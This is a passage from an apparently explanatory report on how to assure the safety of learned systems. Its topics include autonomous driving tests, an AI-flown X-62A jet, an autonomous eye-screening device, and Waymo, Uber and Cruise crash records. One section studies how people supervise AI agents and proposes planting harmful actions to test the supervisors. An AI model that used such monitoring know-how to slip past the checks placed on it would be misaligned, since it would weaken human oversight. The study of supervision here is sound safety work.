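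A fixed margin can be needlessly large for near obstacles, since a camera may misjudge a near obstacle by 30 centimetres and a distant one by 3 metres. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines barrier functions with margins that depend on the system's state, so the controller needs to be cautious only where predictions are poor. For robots among moving obstacles, *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the planner several confidence levels to use in searching for the fastest route that keeps the guarantee.

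Adding the margin can also make the old calibration runs unrepresentative. A car that brakes earlier sees obstacles from different distances, and pedestrians may step out more readily in front of it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this by updating the policy in rounds and using a form of conformal prediction designed to tolerate some change in the data.

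### When conditions change

If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration runs to match. Suppose a tenth of the calibration runs took place at night, but half of the new service will. Engineers should then count each night run nine times as much as each day run when they choose the margin. This works only for conditions that appear in the calibration data, so reweighting can't account for snow if none of the runs took place in it.

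Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the error rate α used to choose the margin after every prediction:

new α = old α + γ(0.05 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α changes. With γ = 0.01, one miss lowers α by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and 19 successes in a row restore α. After 10,000 predictions, the average miss rate is certain to be within about one percentage point of 5%, even if the weather changes every day. If α falls to zero, the margin becomes infinite and the car has to stop.

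*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies the adaptive approach to runtime assurance. The approach is weak for safety because it reacts only after a miss. A car could exceed its margin ten times on the first icy morning and still meet the long-run average. The car must also find out afterwards what the true gap was.

### What survives a software update

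Retraining a network can change its output for any input, so miles driven by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. A thousand cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 18 million miles a month, and would need about 15 months to reach 275 million. If the developer releases an update every month, each version will be replaced before it has driven that far.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old version's driving record an assessor can still count as evidence for the new version. In their scenario, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse.

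| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. No number of miles driven by the old version can rule out the worst case, in which that version was nearly perfect and the update made the system too dangerous. The old version's assessment also relied on 90% confidence in its design, while the assessor knows the new version only by comparison with the old one. If engineers can directly justify the same confidence in the new design, they would do better to assess it from scratch.

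The same problem arises when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car tested in winter and then used in summer, when difficult scenarios are rarer. If we are 90% confident that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving soon stops helping. They leave software updates to future work.

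Aircraft engineers face the problem with assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, warn that changing a learned component can invalidate an accepted case. As a simulated aircraft taxis by camera, they repeatedly calculate the probability that it is within 2 metres of the centreline. This can warn of trouble, but the calculation relies on a model fitted to earlier simulations, so updating the learned component may require new data for that model too.

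Some evidence still applies after a software update. A proof about a backup brake still holds if the update changes neither the brake nor the proof's assumptions. Records of how often it rains or how often cyclists appear also remain useful because they don't depend on the software. Engineers can also replay old camera recordings through the new network and recalculate its errors, although the other drivers in a recording can't react to anything the new version does differently.

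Replay also bounds the new version's failure rate, which can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which their decisions differ. Even if engineers replay 10 million miles and find no differences, the 3/n rule still allows up to 30 changed decisions per 100 million miles. Few of those would kill anyone, but human drivers cause only about one death over that distance.

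## Controlled trials of machines and of their human supervisors

Road driving produces evidence slowly because most miles are uneventful. In a controlled trial, researchers create difficult situations and can repeat them with another machine or with a person. They can also test a human supervisor by setting up the machine to make mistakes.

### When has a simulator tested enough?

Most trials of driving software take place in a simulator. A scenario specifies the road, the weather, the other road users and how they move. The simulator shows the scene to the driving software, applies its commands to a simulated car and updates the scene. Another program, called an oracle, checks for crashes and broken traffic rules.

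It is hard to know when to stop testing. Coverage measures how much of a system's relevant behaviour a set of tests has explored, but measuring it by the share of code the tests have run shows almost nothing about a neural network. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) propose that, for a coverage measure to be useful, two sets of tests with the same coverage should give a system about the same score. Driving has no accepted measure that meets this requirement.

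Listing every scenario doesn't solve the problem. Describing a scene by eight features with ten possible values each gives 100 million combinations. A car that passed them all could still fail because of something the tester never listed, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. Sifakis therefore gives little weight to the billions of simulated miles some companies report, unless the companies can show which situations those miles covered.

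One partial remedy is to choose tests from real driving. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the tests resemble ordinary traffic and include high-risk situations. The selection is systematic, but it can only include situations that drivers in the study encountered.

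### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Li and Sifakis's team tried to avoid the coverage problem by looking for the hardest cases. Suppose a stationary car needs four seconds to cross a main road, and another car is approaching at 20 metres per second. The stationary car has to wait if the other car is less than 80 metres away, and can go if it is further away. The most revealing tests are close to 80 metres, where the autopilot has to switch from waiting to going.

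Every test in their method has at least one safe response, which they calculate from how hard the cars can brake and accelerate. If the cars crash, the autopilot can't blame an impossible situation. They tested four open-source autopilots on merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. These are the totals across all four tasks:

| Autopilot | Test cases | Cases with a defect | Cases with a crash |
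|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4,654 | 1,419 (30%) | 23 |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 515 (23%) | 184 |
| Carla | 3,294 | 743 (23%) | 395 |
| LGSVL | 4,289 | 1,285 (30%) | 803 |

Defects also include broken traffic rules, software failures and blocked roads. Apollo had one of the highest defect rates but by far the fewest crashes, because its software often failed outright during lane changes. Autoware never changed lanes in its 381 lane-change tests, so it had no defects in them.

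The overall defect rate of 27% depends on how the researchers spaced their test points, many of which they put close to the switch from waiting to going. It therefore isn't an estimate of how these autopilots would perform in traffic.

The more important result is that difficulty didn't predict failure. In one set of tests, Apollo was travelling at 15 metres per second and had to change lanes while another car approached. Apollo waited safely when the other car was 40 metres from the point of conflict, but its software failed at 70 metres, even though it had more room. It waited safely at 100 metres and failed again at 170.

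Sifakis warned about this kind of inconsistency in driving tests for machines. Testers can't test only the hardest cases and have to check easier versions too, so the number of tests they need grows enormously.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, applied the same method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, each of which is a single trained system. All four failed at least one test while passing a harder one. Among the four earlier autopilots, which have separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning, only Apollo did this. The two groups had similar failure rates overall. Some of the single-system autopilots also gave different results when the same test was repeated.

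The method can also miss failures. InterFuser and MILE usually got through the traffic-light tests safely, but further checks showed that they would drive through a light that was already red. They may have passed because they ignored the lights altogether. The hard cases involved lights about to change, so they didn't catch a car that never stops for lights.

The Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark, did detect the red-light violations, but its scoring treated all crashes alike, even though other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 crashes in its ordinary traffic situations. Transfuser came second overall despite causing the most crashes in ordinary traffic. A developer could therefore choose the benchmark on which its product looks best, and nobody could say that the choice was wrong.

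Commercial robotaxis are surely much better than these research systems. But anyone who wants to use worst-case tests to approve one should first have to show that it handles easier cases at least as well as hard ones.

### Making rare dangers common

Another approach keeps realistic traffic but makes dangerous events more frequent. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once in 10,000 encounters, and one in 50 of these cut-ins leads to a crash. The crash rate is then one in 500,000 encounters, so an ordinary simulation needs about 50 million encounters to produce 100 crashes.

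Now let the simulated drivers cut in once in every ten encounters. The simulation produces 100 crashes in only 50,000 encounters. Cutting in is 1,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash:

estimated crash rate = (100 × 1/1,000) / 50,000 = 1 in 500,000

The answer is the same, and the test is 1,000 times shorter. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

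The difficult part is deciding which events to make more common, and when. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues improved the training by removing the uneventful moments, so the vehicles learned only from dangerous ones. They reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones. At those rates, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

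Even with that saving, the estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the estimate of how often dangerous events happen. If drivers cut in twice as often as the simulator assumes, the estimated crash rate is half the true rate, however many simulations the developer runs. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* adds that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex scenes, because the results vary so much from run to run. Many accelerated tests therefore use short scenes with only a few moving objects.

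### Do simulated results match the road?

A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. If it is harder than reality or simply wrong, engineers waste time on failures that would never happen outside the simulator.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four kinds of test using a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. The first simulated everything. In the second, the real car moved around the room but its sensors received simulated data. The third added virtual obstacles to the car's real sensor data. The fourth used only the real car and real obstacles.

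Differences in the camera images affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. The third kind of test came closest to reproducing the real car's failures. This suggests that a simulator with excellent physics but unrealistic camera images could still give the wrong answer. But the experiment used a toy-sized car in two rooms, so its results may not apply to a full-sized car in rain at 30 metres per second.

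Evidence from larger systems is incomplete. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Most tried to reduce the difference, and 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 measured more than one important aspect of it, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion or safety outcomes. To show that a car that passes in the simulator would also pass on the road, researchers have to run matching tests in both and compare the verdicts, because more realistic images don't prove it.

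### A fighter jet under a learned controller

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to test experimental flight software. Learned controllers have had real decision authority aboard it in a dangerous task, with unusually strong safeguards.

The flights grew out of the Air Combat Evolution programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), eight companies entered programs in a simulated dogfighting contest, and in 2020 the winning program beat an expert human pilot. A learned agent later flew the X-62A aircraft against simulated opponents. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had also flown practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

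*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis, gives more detail on the precautions for a related kind of flight test, in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation with another. A human pilot flies the aircraft to the test range and back. The network may fly only in good visibility, between a minimum and a maximum altitude, and within a restricted range of manoeuvres. The team plans every flight and tries it in simulation first. The minimum altitude is high enough to rule out hitting the ground, so the trial doesn't need to test whether the network would avoid it.

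These precautions made it reasonable to fly the network before anyone had proved it safe, but they also limit what can be learned from the flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's flights leave out real-world combat sensors, uncooperative opponents, and electronic or other interference. The dogfights showed that a learned controller can fly a real jet through demanding manoeuvres, but they didn't test it in combat conditions.

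Later flights tested a safety filter on the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that repeatedly predicts whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits. Far from a limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the aircraft gets closer, the system blends in more of the backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

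Here λ rises from 0 to 1. In 14 tests over five flights, the filter enforced limits on altitude, acceleration, position and combinations of these. The pilot tried to break the limits and failed every time.

A human pilot flew these tests. The filter does not depend on where a command comes from, so the result is encouraging for learned controllers, but a network may produce faster or stranger commands than a test pilot would. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a similar filter over a learned controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The sample is also small: if the tests were independent, fourteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence.

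### An eye test with no doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and early treatment usually prevents it. Many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. IDx-DR, a system for use in ordinary clinics, takes photographs of the retina and, without a doctor reviewing them first, decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the system's answers with those of an expert centre, which used more detailed images. The system detected 87% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 91% of the others (its specificity). The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018.

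Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. The system will find 87 and miss 13. It will also refer about 81 of the 900 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals will be false alarms. Whether this is acceptable depends on the alternative. A specialist might do better, but only for patients who visit one.

In this trial, unlike in most tests of driving software, the researchers fixed their targets beforehand (85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity) and tested the whole system on new patients in the places where clinics would use it. The task also suits a trial because there is one decision per patient, experts can establish the right answer, and disease that the system misses may be detected at the patient's next yearly test.

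The evidence was still less certain than the headline figures suggest. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was about 82% to 91%, so the true value could be below the 85% target. The main analysis also covered only 819 of the 900 patients because the others lacked complete results.

Later trials measured whether the test helps patients. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate AI eye test or to the usual referral to a specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. This result supports delegation more directly than accuracy alone does, although completing an examination does not necessarily preserve sight.

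Other products did much worse outside their developers' own studies. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven eye-screening algorithms on photographs from almost 24,000 US veterans and found that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A successful trial of one system is therefore weak evidence about another that does the same job.

### Taking back the wheel

A Level 3 car prompts its driver to take over when it reaches a situation it cannot handle, so its safety depends partly on how quickly people can do that. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car would travel 57 metres in the shortest of those times and 771 metres in the longest.

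In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. The drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. A driver with both hands on the wheel may therefore have legally taken over before being in proper control.

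Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeover times. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or other device, and faster when the warning included a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. This last result suggests experiments underestimate real delays, since someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year has had no recent practice.

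Drivers can also fail to intervene when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable driver-assistance system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car ahead moved aside to reveal an obstacle that the system would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit it. Many of them were looking at the obstacle and had their hands on the wheel, but they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks gaze would not have flagged these drivers.

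### Why good machines make poor supervisors

Psychologists call this kind of misplaced trust complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to fly a simple simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored its engines. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught only about a third of them when the system's reliability was constant, compared with about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was to monitor the engines did well, so the problem was partly how those who were also flying divided their attention.

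In the earlier example of a machine that makes ten errors per million decisions, a supervisor had to catch eight of them to match the human rate. A supervisor who caught only a third would leave nearly seven errors per million.

Expertise helps less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

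| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups looked equally good when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that measured only their usual accuracy would not have known how differently they responded to incorrect ones.

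### When people and AI work together

A person and a machine together usually do no better than the better of the two alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments with 370 results. It measured differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores are spread.

On average, people and AI working together scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone, and 0.64 standard deviations above people working without AI. The AI therefore helped people, but in many cases it would have done better alone.

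The average combines gains and losses. Combining people with the AI improved on the people alone by 0.46 when the people were better at the task, but was worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at the task can tell when to accept the AI's answer, whereas people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, such as classifying images. On creative tasks, such as writing, they did slightly better on average, but the gain could have been due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

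These results weaken the safety argument for having a human approve every decision. If the machine is already better at the task, the approval step may add errors. The results don't affect the argument about responsibility, since a society could accept more errors so that someone remains answerable. The studies were published before mid-2023, and in most of them the AI gave advice and a person decided. A supervisor who only steps in to stop dangerous actions might do better.

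### Approving what an agent does

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how 248 people supervised a language-model agent on everyday tasks, varying whether they could edit its plan and control each step. User involvement could improve the results when the plan was good. However, people readily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong, and letting them edit the plan didn't reliably fix this.

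Outside the laboratory, people seem to tire of approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

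This change from checking every step to watching for trouble may be sensible. But the figures don't show how many harmful actions either group missed, because nobody knows how many there were. A trial could measure this by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones, as Dratsch and colleagues did with the breast scans.

### Mistakes on purpose

Ordinary records rarely show the errors a supervisor misses. A machine that makes one error per million decisions takes about 100 million decisions to produce 100 errors, and any error that nobody notices goes uncounted. In a trial, researchers can plant 100 errors among 1,000 decisions and finish in days. If the supervisor catches 80 of them, the supervisor's true detection rate is probably between about 71% and 87%.

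But planting so many errors changes the task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors in a trial where one decision in ten is wrong would probably catch a far smaller share if only one in a million were wrong.

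Airports partly solve this problem with X-ray machines that can insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many of these pictures they miss during normal work. A company could test the supervisor of an AI agent in the same way, by occasionally presenting a harmful action for approval and cancelling it if the supervisor accepts. This is much harder to do safely with a car travelling at 30 metres per second. The test would also cover only the kinds of error the company had already thought of.

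## Crash records and accident investigations

Once a machine has decision authority on public roads, it also encounters dangers that nobody thought to test for. People can learn from its record by comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers, or by reconstructing a single crash to find out why it happened.

### Waymo's first 271 million miles

US companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, but they do not have to report how far the cars drive. Waymo, a sister company of Google with robotaxis in more than ten US cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of what is known about robotaxi crash rates concerns Waymo.

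By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
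| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison, published by Waymo's researchers in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles.

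The improvement varies widely by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the independent studies suggest that in most of them another driver ran into the Waymo car.

### What independent analysts found

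In January 2026, Henry Liu, who directs a University of Michigan centre that studies automated driving, complained to David Zipper of not having seen any unbiased, transparent analysis of robotaxi safety (*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper, 2026). Six months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, published an independent analysis.

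Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. After removing many duplicates and records of events that weren't crashes, such as a car running over small debris, they had 736 crashes involving several companies. They read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

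Those cars had covered about 50 million miles. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. That is a reduction of 68%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

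Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a reportable crash. Police were also involved in only 68% of the crashes coded as clearly reportable, so if anything, the method probably overstates Waymo's rate.

The other companies don't publish enough mileage for such a comparison, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate. In rear-end crashes serious enough to cause an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This comparison can't show whether any company's cars crash less often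 overall, and Waymo's cars dominate the data.

Insurance claims data don't depend on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study came from the reinsurer Swiss Re, but Waymo collaborated on it. US insurers aren't ready to price automated miles differently yet. Their trade association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, size and causes of losses and on repair costs, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

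### The human in the comparison

There is no record of how human drivers would have done on Waymo's exact trips, so researchers have to build a benchmark. Waymo's benchmark starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then gives more weight to the parts of each area where Waymo drives most, and raises the injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

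The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because one crash can involve more than one driver. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles is as safe as they are, but comparing its rate with human crashes per mile makes it look twice as bad.

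The IIHS researchers built their human rates separately, without the correction for unreported crashes or the weighting by neighbourhood. Applying Waymo's correction to their figures shows how much the weighting matters. These are injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Human rate, IIHS | IIHS rate with unreported crashes added | Human rate, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
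| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The two benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the IIHS figure. Some of that gap is surely justified, because Waymo drives a lot in the city centre, which is more dangerous than the suburbs that the IIHS figure includes. The benchmarks also cover different periods. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. With the lower IIHS rate for San Francisco, the expected total would be about 625 and the overall reduction would be 71% instead of 82%.

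In a September 2026 statement, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. With the lower San Francisco rate, the number of avoided injury crashes would be about 440. Waymo's rate is at least 64% lower in all four cities with either benchmark, so the direction of the result is well supported, but the number of people who avoided injury is much less certain than the statement suggests.

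Several other differences could bias the comparison:

- **Minor crashes.** Robotaxi companies report nearly everything. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Counting those against human crashes in police records would make Waymo look far worse than it is.
- **Slow roads.** Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both benchmarks exclude freeways, but neither adjusts for the speed limit on the remaining roads.
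- **Time and weather.** Late-night driving is more dangerous, and neither benchmark adjusts for the hour. Waymo had a larger share of its crashes in the dark, so this may count unfairly against it. None of its main cities gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it.
- **Empty cars.** About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang finds that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone.

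Whether the last of these is a bias depends on the question. An empty car puts fewer people at risk, however well it drives. Airbag deployments are a better measure of driving because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that rate is also 82% lower. Empty trips also add crash risk without carrying a passenger. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger are twice the published rate, or about 1.34 per million, which is still well below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77.

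The average human driver may also be the wrong benchmark. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while a robotaxi often replaces a professional. One report on New York concluded that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the city's existing for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, rejects that conclusion. Waymo says nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed for a good comparison with taxis, so the dispute will be hard to settle.

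Finally, the crash rate measures the whole service, including its remote workers, rather than the learned driver alone. A Waymo car can request information from a remote worker when its software is uncertain about a scene. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, has suggested that remote operations may have played a part. If they did, a fleet with fewer remote workers per car could perform worse even with identical software.

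### Are there enough miles to say anything about deaths?

Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but its record does not quite fit their calculation, which assumes no deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time the fleet had driven 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at Berkeley, divides Waymo's miles by the deaths and gets a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. This comparison has the same unit problem, because a fatal crash often involves several drivers but counts only once in the national figure. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million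 miles, slightly more than Waymo's two.

Over 271 million miles, we would expect human drivers to have six fatal crashes. Waymo reports only three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and doesn't publish the number of deaths separately. If two of the three were fatal, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of having two or fewer fatal crashes. If all three were fatal, the chance of having three or fewer would be 15%. The record is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual 95% standard, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a conclusion about deaths.

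Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the earlier argument about unknown rare events, estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo had driven just over 220 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in 2035, though it could get there sooner because the fleet is growing. The total also combines miles from many software versions. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, which would make the date much later.

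### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles for any comparison with human drivers. The available figure, 380,000 driverless miles as of late July 2026, is secondhand, from a Chinese news report, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Even if there had been no injury crashes in those miles, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate was below 7.9 per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, where Tesla started, is 3.25, so a record with no injury crashes would not rule out a rate twice that of human drivers.

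The largest Chinese service, Baidu's Apollo Go, has driven much further. Baidu has reported about one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 per million miles if we count airbags in any vehicle and 0.05 if we count only those in its own cars. Baidu's rate is therefore either just over half of Waymo's or about three times as high, depending on which airbags Baidu counts. A fair comparison would also need crash lists and a human benchmark for the Chinese cities where Apollo Go operates.

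### Uber in Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was more than 100 metres away and needed about 40 metres to stop with moderate braking. But the software repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

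The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The human supervisor was looking at a phone, and Uber had programmed the software to wait one second at this point to avoid braking for false alarms. Full braking on a dry road during that second would not have prevented the crash, but it could have cut the impact speed from about 17 metres per second to about 8.

A proof about the planner would probably have missed this, because such proofs assume that the labels and predicted paths are correct. A simple test would have found it, since a person crossing in the middle of a block is an ordinary scenario. A runtime check that ignored labels and braked for any object that might enter the car's path would also have caught it. The car had a similar system, Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. When Volvo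 simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

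According to the recall notice Cruise filed with NHTSA, the software mistook the collision for a side impact. It was designed to pull over after a side impact, which is normally sensible, but the assumption that pulling over is a safe fallback failed here. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the car switched to its backup from a state in which the backup was dangerous.

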